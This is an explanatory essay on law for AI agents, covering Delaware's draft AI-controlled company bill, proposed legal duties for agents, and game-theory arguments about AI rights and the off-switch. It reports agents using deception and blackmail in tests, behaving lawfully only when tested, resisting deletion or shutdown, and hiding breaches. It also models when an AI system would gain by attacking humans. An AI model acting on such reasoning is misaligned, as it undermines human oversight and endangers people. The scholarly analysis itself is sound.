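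The bakery may be able to collect the other 600,000 from the wholesaler, depending on what the wholesaler did. In general, only the AIC is liable for its debts. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted, the bakery cannot win merely by arguing that the AIC was the wholesaler's instrument or that the agent was acting on the wholesaler's behalf.

| What the bakery can prove | How it could reach the wholesaler |
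|---|---|
| The wholesaler used the AIC to sell flour it knew was contaminated | Exception for fraud and wilful lawbreaking |
| The wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the AIC was trading outside its stated purpose | Exception for business outside the purpose |
| The AIC had too little capital when the agent signed | The bar on the instrument and agency arguments falls away, and creditors can claim the missing capital |
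| The wholesaler set up the agent carelessly | Ordinary negligence law, which still covers a member's own conduct |
| The agent ignored the report and the wholesaler did nothing wrong | Only the continuing duty to fund the AIC |

The draft's exception for wilful lawbreaking also covers a person who should have known that the law prohibited such conduct. But it applies only if the member used the AIC to break the law, and the presumptions about knowledge and intent apply to the agent and the AIC, not to the member. If the agent ignored the laboratory report without prompting, neither this exception nor the one about purpose would help the bakery.

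The duty to fund could be the most important clause in the bill. The member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce this. After the judgment the AIC owes 900,000 dollars, and to be adequately capitalised its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than 100,000 dollars, so it would need more than 1,000,000. It has 300,000, so on a literal reading the wholesaler must put in just over 700,000 dollars, and the bakery gets everything it is owed.

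If so, the shield barely exists, because the member would have to top up the AIC whenever it could not pay a judgment. But under the clause that creates the shield, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts solely because it is the member, even indirectly, "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court might therefore decide that the member has to fund the business for its foreseeable needs but does not have to cover a loss afterwards. Zeberkiewicz's account of the bill's aim, that owners should not automatically owe what the entity owes, supports this reading. The bakery would then lose 600,000 dollars. Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, has questioned whether the AIC would give owners the intended protection at all, as Jenkins notes in *Alternative Entities* (2026).

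Suing the wholesaler has other drawbacks. The AIC must generally reimburse the wholesaler for the cost of being sued as its member, so the wholesaler's legal bills may come out of the same 300,000 dollars. The wholesaler could also be an LLC with little money, whose human owners have limited liability too. The committee would check the wholesaler's finances on admission, but the continuing capital test applies only to the AIC.

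The bakery knew about the liability shield and could have demanded a guarantee from the wholesaler before signing, but a customer with a peanut allergy who ate the bread could not. Limited liability has always been harder to justify against strangers whom a company injures than against businesses that choose to lend to it or trade with it, but the draft treats both groups alike.

### Closing down and keeping records

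The member can dissolve an AIC at any time. An AIC also dissolves automatically if it loses its member, for instance because the member goes bankrupt. If an AIC breaks the law or runs short of capital, a creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. The AIC then collects its assets, pays its creditors and gives the member whatever is left. If there is not enough for everyone, it pays the state's annual tax first.

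An AIC that wants to bar claims from creditors it knows about must give them at least 120 days to submit them. For other claimants, it can publish a notice in a newspaper, after which they have three years to sue. If the AIC has already paid out its remaining money, these claimants can recover from the member, but only up to the amount the member received after dissolution.

A member has to keep its records for only two years after leaving the sandbox, so someone who sues in the third year might find that the log of the agent's actions no longer exists.

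The public would not see the log. The certificate of formation is public, but the draft exempts from Delaware's public-records law everything that applicants and members submit to the sandbox's officials, including the test plans, the periodic reports and the agent's records. Officials may share these with other agencies, auditors and grand juries, and a victim who sues could demand them from the AIC. But a bakery deciding whether to trust an AIC could not look up earlier complaints against it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company would hesitate to hand over the details of its software if competitors could request them. Secrecy is harder to justify for complaints and accidents, because the trial is meant to show how often things go wrong.

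The committee must publish a final report on the trial within six months of the last test. But the Act expires 36 months after enactment, and the last tests could run until about then, so the report might fall due after the duty to write it has lapsed. As drafted, the bill therefore does not quite guarantee legislators the full record that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise the trial will give them for deciding what comes next.

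### The dispute over the draft

Supporters say that AI agents are already doing business and that courts should be able to find them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that an AIC makes an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable" and gives victims a specific entity to sue for damages. They expect that without this legal form, autonomous commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Callahan told his committee that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to share-trading platforms and that it is unclear who is accountable when such agents cause losses.

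Morgan Stanley is a poor example, because a bank is liable for the trades its software makes. Similarly, if the wholesaler had used an AI agent to sell the flour directly, the bakery could have sued the wholesaler for the full 900,000 dollars. In these cases, the AIC only replaces one defendant with another, which may have less money but keeps better records. The argument about anonymous networks is better, since the victims of an agent with no known owner have nobody to sue. But joining the sandbox is voluntary, and a business that wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

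Critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed too generous and that its supporters had not sufficiently justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins, a writer on corporate law, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Zeberkiewicz answers that the AIC does what any LLC does, and that the shield would persuade companies to take part.

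The comparison with an ordinary LLC partly supports him. The wholesaler could already put an AI agent in charge of an ordinary subsidiary, and Delaware would not require minimum capital, a log of the agent's actions or a warning to customers. The AIC is stricter in these respects, but in exchange its owner could get exemptions from state rules and a statutory bar on some of the arguments for holding owners liable. Courts seldom accept those arguments, so the extra protection may be small, but it would apply precisely when an agent did something nobody had told it to do. A legislature could keep the capital rules and the log but drop the bar.

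The most powerful critic so far is James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee. On 26 October 2026 he wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents on the plan, including any safety assessments and details of industry's role in it. He argued that AICs would help their human owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by AI, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of Ars Technica's reporting, he also feared that companies were using state plans like this one to get rules that would shut out competitors.

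An article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez partly answers Comer's question about industry. They describe the framework as the work of a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai" and invite companies that build AI agents to join. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, objected that the official who would run the trial was promoting it together with the head of a firm in the business. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's article disclosed both roles. Norm Ai sells compliance, so it could still gain from rules that require AI-run companies to document everything they do. Legislators therefore have reason to take advice from others as well, although this does not make the rules bad.

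Delaware has a financial interest too. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The trial itself would earn little. Each AIC would pay 1,000 dollars a year in tax, so 20,000 of them would raise 20 million dollars, about one percent of what companies already pay. The larger revenue would come only if the legislature made AICs permanent. The Secretary of State has said that she wants this to happen if the tests go well, and she would chair the committee that reports on them.

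Quinn reported that, as of 19 November 2026, no one had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs three-fifths of each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. Meyer's office has said it is reviewing Comer's letter.

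## Legal duties without legal rights

Delaware's draft gives an AI agent a few duties of its own, sets no penalty for breaking them, and leaves the company to pay for whatever goes wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law give AI agents duties about as broad as those of a human being, but no rights. Developers would also have to design agents that obey these duties even when their users tell them not to, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The proposal is aimed at "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever this helps the user and they expect to get away with it.

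O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent with legal duties a "legal actor". They distinguish this from a legal person, which in their usage also has rights. Duties without rights are rare, and the only historical example they give is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also wonder whether people would keep withholding rights from agents that had become important to the economy.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers more comfortable precedents. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and the communities of owners in blocks of flats. They have their own tax numbers, hold separate assets and can be sued and fined in their own name. The British authorised unit trust is similar, and needs the financial regulator's approval to operate. A legislature could treat AI agents the same way, with a fund to pay their fines.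 But people own and run all these entities, so the entities are good precedents for attaching a fine to a fund, as the Roman *peculium* was, but not for expecting a machine to understand and obey a duty.

### What a duty on the agent adds

The people around an AI agent already have legal duties. A user who tells an agent to commit fraud, for example, is guilty of fraud himself. But O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that no law currently applies to AI systems themselves, so telling one to follow the law is like telling a cow to follow it.

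One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that California and New York already do something like this. Their statutes on the most advanced models refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. O'Keefe thinks the comparison will fail as agents do things that no human can, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or erasing their own memories. It also fails for rules written only for machines, such as a ban on agents erasing their memories before an audit, because a human could not break them.

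O'Keefe's other argument is that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee broke a legal duty, so a court that wanted to treat the user as the agent's employer would first have to find that the agent had broken one. This argument is weaker, since a legislature could make users liable as if the agent were an employee, much as the EU's expert group suggested for robots that replace nurses.

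O'Keefe and colleagues give an example that existing legal duties do not cover. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the missed doses permanently damage his eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state is immune.

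A duty on the agent would make the forgery unlawful but would not compensate the prisoner. To compensate the prisoner, the legislature would have to waive the state's immunity or set up a fund. The duty would give developers and officials a standard for building and testing the agent beforehand, so that it refuses to forge the note.

### A rule the agent can apply

Language models can read statutes directly, whereas lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate each one into code before a machine could follow it. When law professors graded GPT-3.5's exam answers in 2022, its best mark was a B, but OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+s, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge.

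It is harder to decide which laws an agent must follow and whose reading of them counts. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law and worry less about minor offences such as jaywalking. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful. But many rules that bind the government never reach a court. And if every agent followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change the conduct of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

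An agent also should not necessarily obey every rule to the letter. Legislatures write some rules expecting them to be enforced inconsistently. At the workshop, scholars discussed what would happen if software applied the EU's data protection law everywhere. Rules that officials seldom enforce would suddenly have practical consequences.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design such a framework from scratch, and proposes adapting the existing law of agency step by step. Under agency law, a human agent already need not obey an unlawful order and is personally liable for carrying one out. But these rules apply only because human agents have legal duties of their own, and someone would still have to give AI agents such duties.

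### Reasonable persons and guilty minds

Much of the law judges conduct by human standards. Someone is negligent if he takes less care than a "reasonable person" would, and most serious crimes require a "guilty mind". Kolt describes two ways to apply these standards to machines. Courts could adapt them, for instance by asking what a reasonable robot would have done. Or developers could design agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, which would leave the standards unchanged.

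The flour agent promised a bakery that a batch contained no peanut, although its files held a laboratory report showing traces. A careful human salesperson might not have opened the report, but an agent can read all its files in seconds, so the human standard is probably too low. One proposal discussed at the workshop would compare accident rates instead. An AI system would be unreasonable if it caused injuries at a higher rate than humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work, taken together.

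Suppose human drivers make 8 million deliveries a year and injure 80 people, while AI drivers make 2 million and injure 10. The combined rate is 9 injuries per million deliveries. An AI driver with a rate of 9.5 would fail that standard, although it is safer than the average human driver, whose rate is 10. If AI drivers later make 8 million of the 10 million deliveries and both groups' injury rates stay the same, the combined rate falls to 6 per million, so the standard becomes stricter as AI drivers make more of the deliveries. This standard suits driving, where accidents are common enough to count, but it would be of little use for the prison agent, which may forge only one note.

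To establish a guilty mind, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring an agent's state of mind from evidence, as juries do with people. A court could presume that an agent knows any information someone has put into it, which is close to the presumption in Delaware's draft. The agent's instructions would be evidence of its intent, and so would the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the flour agent wrote that mentioning peanuts would lose the sale, few jurors would doubt that it meant to deceive. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because what a model writes may not reflect what produced its decision. Researchers hope eventually to check whether it does by examining the model's internal workings.

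Some philosophers would object that software has no mind, so it cannot have a guilty one. The scholars at the workshop split evenly on whether the law should look for a human's actual experience or for the mental state that best explains and predicts his behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred the second approach, which does not require consciousness.

The law could also drop the mental element. An agent would then commit a "deceptive business practice*" (the asterisk marks the machine version) if it made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Violations would be easier to prove, and the rule would be a clearer target for training. It would also be stricter, because it would cover some careless statements that are not crimes when humans make them. The added strictness matters mainly to owners who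 have to pay their agents' fines.

### Finding a breach

Someone also has to notice the breach. The bakery finds out about the peanut because customers eat the bread, but an agent that trades on inside information leaves no obvious victim, and detection may be slow. Kolt warns that highly capable agents might avoid open violations while committing others that humans cannot readily detect. Other AI systems could watch for these violations, provided that people can trust those systems.

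Several scholars at the workshop doubted that a court could fairly find an agent in breach without giving it some rights, such as a lawyer, an appeal and the use of legal defences. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in their report that this "seems correct", so their proposal is now for duties with few rights. They may have conceded more than they needed to. English law lets a claimant sue a ship, and the owner comes to court to defend it. An agent's owner could defend the agent in the same way, at least where the owner would bear the loss, and the court would hear both sides without giving the agent any rights.

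### Whether punishment deters a machine

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences. An AI henchman treats the law this way on its user's behalf. Suppose the flour agent can earn its owner an extra $40,000 by hiding the laboratory report, with a one-in-five chance of being caught. Hiding the report is profitable on average unless the fine is more than $200,000 (40,000 / 0.2). If the agent's fund holds only $100,000, the largest fine it can pay costs $20,000 on average (0.2 × 100,000), half of what the lie earns, so the agent is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay a fine large enough to deter it.

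Even this assumes the agent minds losing the fund. A fine deters an agent only if it owns money or needs it for a purpose, and deletion does so only if the agent cares about continuing or has a goal that requires it to continue. Some sanctions are still useful even if they don't deter anyone.

| Sanction | Deters the agent only if | What it does anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | It wants the money or needs it for a goal | Can help to pay victims |
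| Suspension | It has a goal that cannot wait | Stops further harm for a time |
| Deletion | It has a goal that requires it to continue | Removes a dangerous system |
| Retraining | It wants to keep its present aims | May correct the fault |
| Cancelling the contract | It wants the deal for its user | Frees the victim from the bargain |

A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid deletion, as Kurki observed, so the threat of deletion can sometimes deter it. But it is hard to choose what to delete. Deleting only the instance that lied to the bakery leaves the stored model intact and its other instances running, and that instance may have been about to finish anyway. Deleting the stored model would also shut down instances that were working lawfully for other people.

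Kolt adds that developers and users may be reluctant to build in sanctions that cost them business, and that nobody may be able to disable an agent more capable than its overseers. The threat could also backfire, because wanting to avoid deletion gives an agent a reason to hide its breaches and resist being switched off, as well as a reason to obey the law.

An agent might respond better to rewards. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft idea by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which a customer promises a trusted human some benefit if the agent performs its contract. The human then makes a legally non-binding promise to deliver that benefit to the agent in whatever form the agent requested. Other scholars would give agents rights of their own so that the agents have something to lose.

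### Training and testing for obedience

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that AI agents obey the law from what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, rather than out of fear. People who take this view use the law as a standard for their own conduct and do not merely calculate the penalty. An agent need not hold this attitude, as long as its developers can train it to act as if it did. Company law has a similar aim. Delaware grants charters only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duties, and courts can dissolve a company that persistently breaks the law.

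OpenAI's published rules already tell its models to comply with applicable laws. Kolt points out that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models does not list legal compliance among its "hard constraints". A legislature could require developers to include such a constraint. Kolt also reports that simply instructing an agent to comply with the relevant law can make it do so more often.

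Hernandez Delgado thinks that the legal part of the proposal is feasible but doubts the technical part. In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, capable agents turned to deception and blackmail without being asked, and often ignored explicit prohibitions. She worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to behave lawfully during tests but behaves differently later. Models can often tell when they are being tested, so a good score may show only that the agent recognised the test.

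Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may look for loopholes, while one trained on the spirit has to judge what a rule is for. That judgment brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by choosing law as the standard. They have a partial answer, since courts can settle disputes about what a statute means and no comparable body can settle disputes about ethics, but the agent has to act before the court rules.

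O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to test whether an AI agent obeys the law before giving it government power, and to refuse to use any that fail. The case for testing is strongest in government, because immunity makes lawsuits a weak threat and because a would-be dictator now needs soldiers and officials who may refuse his orders. For private companies, O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure that requiring a licence would justify the harm to innovation and liberty. They suggest that developers might only have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

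Officials would also have to choose a pass mark. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correctly refused between 85 and 99 percent of the forbidden requests in its tests, and accepted only 71 to 85 percent of the permitted ones. With a 99 percent refusal rate, an agent that received a million unlawful orders would carry out 10,000 of them, and a stricter agent might turn away more honest users. Refusing to deploy an agent that fails is still better than threatening it afterwards, because it does not depend on the agent fearing punishment. Tests cannot catch an agent that behaves well only while being tested, so officials would need to monitor agents after deployment and be able to restrict what they can do.

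### Whether people would escape blame

Critics fear that a duty on the machine would draw attention away from the people who built and used it. This was the complaint against the EU's electronic person, and it came up repeatedly at the workshop. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the agent's duty would come on top of a duty on developers and users to ensure it follows the law. They grant that we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so, and the stabber would be no less guilty.

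An AI agent and the people behind it can both be liable for the same loss, just as the injured patient could claim from the care robot's fund and from its maker. The victim loses out only if the law also shields those people from liability, as Delaware's draft does. A legislature can impose the duty on the agent without shielding them.

One standard discussed at the workshop would link the two kinds of blame more closely by demanding less care of a developer the more reasonably its AI system behaved. That would reward developers for building careful systems, but it would also give them a reason to argue in court that the system behaved well. Liability may not change developers' conduct much if insurers pay the claims, unless the insurers price the risk accurately or make their clients safer. O'Keefe and colleagues report that insurance against cyberattacks seems to have done little to improve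 security.

The reply is least convincing when the user did nothing wrong. For example, the user might ask an agent to collect a debt, and the agent might do it by blackmail. It would seem unjust to treat the user as a blackmailer, but if the user doesn't have to compensate the victim and the agent's fund is empty, the victim bears the loss. A legislature could make the user or the developer pay for the damage without proof of fault, and keep criminal punishment for people who intended the crime or recklessly allowed it.

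## Rights as an incentive for AI systems to cooperate

Some scholars would give AI systems rights mainly to protect humans, because systems with rights would have something to lose by attacking the people they trade with. Sudia expected machines to become model citizens for much the same reason. Later writers have tried to work out when this reasoning holds, which depends mostly on what humans have to offer and how easily a machine could take it by force.

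### Hanson's case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people worry too much about what robots will value, and should instead want robots that obey a law both sides accept. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, he wrote, "then you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". People who have to emigrate, he pointed out, look for a country where they can earn a living, buy what they need and feel safe from robbery, and don't choose one by its answers to a survey on values. Hanson disagreed both with his students, most of whom wanted weak, stupid robots that humans could easily kill, and with experts at a workshop, who would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values.

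As long as robots are about as capable as humans, the two can be business partners. Once robots are far more capable, humans will have little to sell, and Hanson compares them to people who retire abroad, live on what they own and need their hosts to respect property. He thought robots might respect humans' property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, presumably because a robot that helped to rob humans would weaken the rule that protects its own belongings.

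That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a legal system can protect some people's property and not others'. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between planters while treating enslaved people as property. AI systems could easily tell humans from other AI systems, so they could deny humans property rights without putting their own at risk.

### A game between humans and AI systems

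In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the argument as a formal game. The game concerns AI systems that can plan strategically, have some goals humans do not share and are moderately powerful. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control, but it could lose a great deal in a fight.

Because a company owns its AI system, it may delete or retrain the system whenever it likes. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company gains by replacing it. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and since the police and the government would take the company's side, it has a reason to disable them too. Such resistance could endanger everyone, including people who gain nothing from the replacement.

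Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them totally. For AI systems, it means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides would aim for a final victory, because a half-measure invites retaliation. They give the outcomes invented values:

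| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

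Legal duties would not help here, because no court could threaten an AI system with anything worse than the deletion it already expects. This is a good reason to doubt that penalties alone would control such a system, but it does not affect O'Keefe and colleagues' main plan to train agents to obey the law whatever the penalty.

### Why a ban on deletion would not be enough

A legislature could forbid people to delete AI systems without good reason. Owners could still make the systems work for them all day, so Salib and Goldstein replace the humans' option to attack with an option to exploit. Suppose the ban makes exploitation milder, so that humans get 3,500 from it instead of 5,000 and the AI systems get 1,500 instead of nothing. The AI systems now do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the systems than by leaving them alone,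 which would get humans 3,000.

This peace lasts only while humans keep exploiting the AI systems. If humans left them alone, the AI systems would gain by attacking, because their payoff would be 5,000 instead of 3,000.

This arrangement is also fragile. The AI systems must get more than 1,000 to be willing to obey, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were slightly more destructive and yielded only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. Whatever the ban gives the AI systems also comes out of the humans' share, so the AI systems would expect humans to repeal it. Humans would be especially tempted to do so if they thought the AI systems would soon be stronger.

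### Why trade might work

Salib and Goldstein have in mind ordinary bargains that benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own purposes. If either side cheated, the other could sue. Salib and Goldstein do not propose a contract in which humans and AI systems promise not to destroy each other, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

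In their model, each side gains 3 from a trade that both honour, while a side that attacks successfully gains 5,000. But an attack happens only once and trade can continue, so peace is more profitable after 1,667 trades, when each side has gained 5,001.

An AI system would need three kinds of right for this to work:

- **Contract.** It must be able to enforce the other side's promises.
- **Property.** Otherwise its owner or the government could confiscate what it earned.
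- **Tort.** It must be able to sue people who deliberately harm it, or they could extort its earnings by threatening to destroy it.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the need for security with the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after rich Jewish merchants and took all their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because a lender could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

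Companies already have all these rights almost everywhere. But Delaware's proposed AIC would not give the AI agent an incentive to cooperate, because the profits would belong to the company's human-controlled member and the agent would gain nothing from them.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies linking it to conflict. In all these cases, however, the traders were humans with roughly similar abilities, and neither side could copy itself or hope to manage entirely without the other's labour.

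The figure of 1,667 trades also depends on generous assumptions. In the model, an attacker's final score is 5,000 whatever it earned before, so an AI system that attacks after 1,000 trades forfeits the 3,000 it has already gained. A real attacker could keep its earlier gains, and then only the prospect of future trade would deter it. The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, although richer humans would have more to seize.

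Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed before peace became the better choice. But discounted gains add up to a limited total. If each trade counts for 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300 in total (3 / 0.01), so no number of trades would outweigh 5,000.

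### An illustration: when future trade outweighs an attack

A simpler calculation avoids these problems by counting only future gains. Let *t* be what an AI system gains from each round of trade, and *g* what it would gain from a single successful attack. Let *d* be the weight it gives each round relative to the one before, which reflects its patience and the chance that trade will continue. All future trade is worth *t* / (1 − *d*), and peace holds as long as this exceeds *g*. The numbers below are invented.

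| Situation | *t* | *d* | Value of future trade | *g* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade is likely to continue | 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 15 | Peace |
| Trade is less likely to continue | 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 15 | Attack |
| Human labour loses half its value | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 15 | Attack |
| An attack becomes easier | 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 25 | Attack |

With *t* at 2 and *g* at 15, the tipping point is a *d* of about 0.87, so a modest change in expectations can end the peace. If an AI system sees a 20 percent chance in each round that a legislature will repeal its rights, its *d* is at most 0.8. That is below the tipping point, so the system attacks even if it is perfectly patient. The same happens if it expects its owner to replace it with a newer model. Rights that a legislature might soon withdraw would give little protection to either side.

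The last two rows matter most in the long run, because more capable AI systems might need human labour less and find an attack easier. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a similar test, under which an AI system would seem to gain from taking a human's property when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human might produce with it.

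Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other not to strike first. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI system that trades peacefully while humans attack gets nothing. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI system does better to attack first once it thinks the chance of a human attack is above about one in a thousand. If trade is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless it thinks that chance is above five in six. Peace is therefore much safer when trade is worth far more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights early, while humans could still dominate the AI systems, would help to build trust because humans would be giving something up.

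### Britain's working horses

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling AI systems at or above human level, doubt that trade would protect people for long. They quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 as the internal combustion engine took over much of their work. Clark points out that every horse could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered the cost of its feed.

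Salib and Goldstein's best reply is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could complete her own tax return in half an hour, but she could earn $500 in that time, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Likewise, an AI system could be better than humans at everything and still hire them to look after its servers, if it had more valuable uses for the computing power that a repair robot would need. It would then gain more from leaving the repairs to humans as it became more capable.

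This reply is limited because comparative advantage means that some wage will attract an employer, but the worker may not be able to live on it. Salib and Goldstein accept this and say the outcome depends on what AI systems are short of. If they are short of specialised chips, which humans do not need to survive, they can pay humans generously in things that are easy for them to make, such as medicines. If they are short of energy, every person they keep alive uses up some of it, and they would do better to let humans starve. The horses were in much the same position, since their feed took land and labour that people could put to other uses. Salib and Goldstein think that either shortage is possible, and hope that a very capable AI system would end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

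Hanson concedes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that most horses could not earn enough to live on. But his retirement argument does not require humans to earn wages, because humans, unlike horses, own land, companies and power stations, and could live on the income. This answers the point about wages but leaves humans entirely dependent on AI systems respecting their property. In the illustration, *t* would fall towards zero, and little except the losses they would suffer would stop AI systems from attacking.

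Supporters of Hanson's idea point out that the young could rob the old but don't. But young people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems would have neither of these reasons to hold back.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also object that comparative advantage only explains why two existing parties should trade. An AI system might prefer to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner, much as people clear a forest to build houses.

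The remaining protection is that a war would be destructive. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, half of the 80 percent left, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them a larger share. To keep war destructive as AI systems improve, Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. Humans could live without those chips more easily than AI systems could.

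An AI system could also ruin people without breaking any property law. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that a sufficiently clever one could sell people addictive products or talk them into a series of bad bargains until they had almost nothing left. A legislature could respond by letting adults cancel contracts with AI systems, much as most American states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy think, however, that in the end only trustworthy AI systems could enforce such a right.

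### The dispute over the off-switch

Several prominent people oppose rights for AI systems because they want to be able to turn the systems off. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told the *Guardian* that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". The historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have voiced the same concern.

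Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the fear confuses an off-switch with a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system and stores its weights (the numbers set by training) and its current state so that someone can restart it later, whereas a kill-switch deletes the system permanently. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation where safety required one, even if the AI system had the fundamental rights of a natural person, although the law might not allow deletion.

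In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish rights that a state may restrict or withdraw, the only kind companies hold, from rights that it may not, such as life and due process, which belong to natural persons. They choose natural personhood for AI systems, the status that is hardest to reconcile with a shutdown. If a system with only a company's rights became dangerous, the state could take those rights away. A system with a right to life would be harder to deal with, but suspending it would not end its existence.

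The legal argument rests on two familiar principles. Courts balance conflicting rights, here the AI system's right to continue and the human right to protection from catastrophe. Due process requires the state to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's life, liberty or property. States already jail people under these principles. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing* adds that the procedure would have to be transparent and proportionate, and that the AI system would need a representative and a way to appeal. Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted reviewer, possibly another AI system, check periodically or continually whether a system is safe.

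American law also lets officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards, so an AI system would not necessarily have time to escape while its lawyer prepared. The hearings would still add administrative work.

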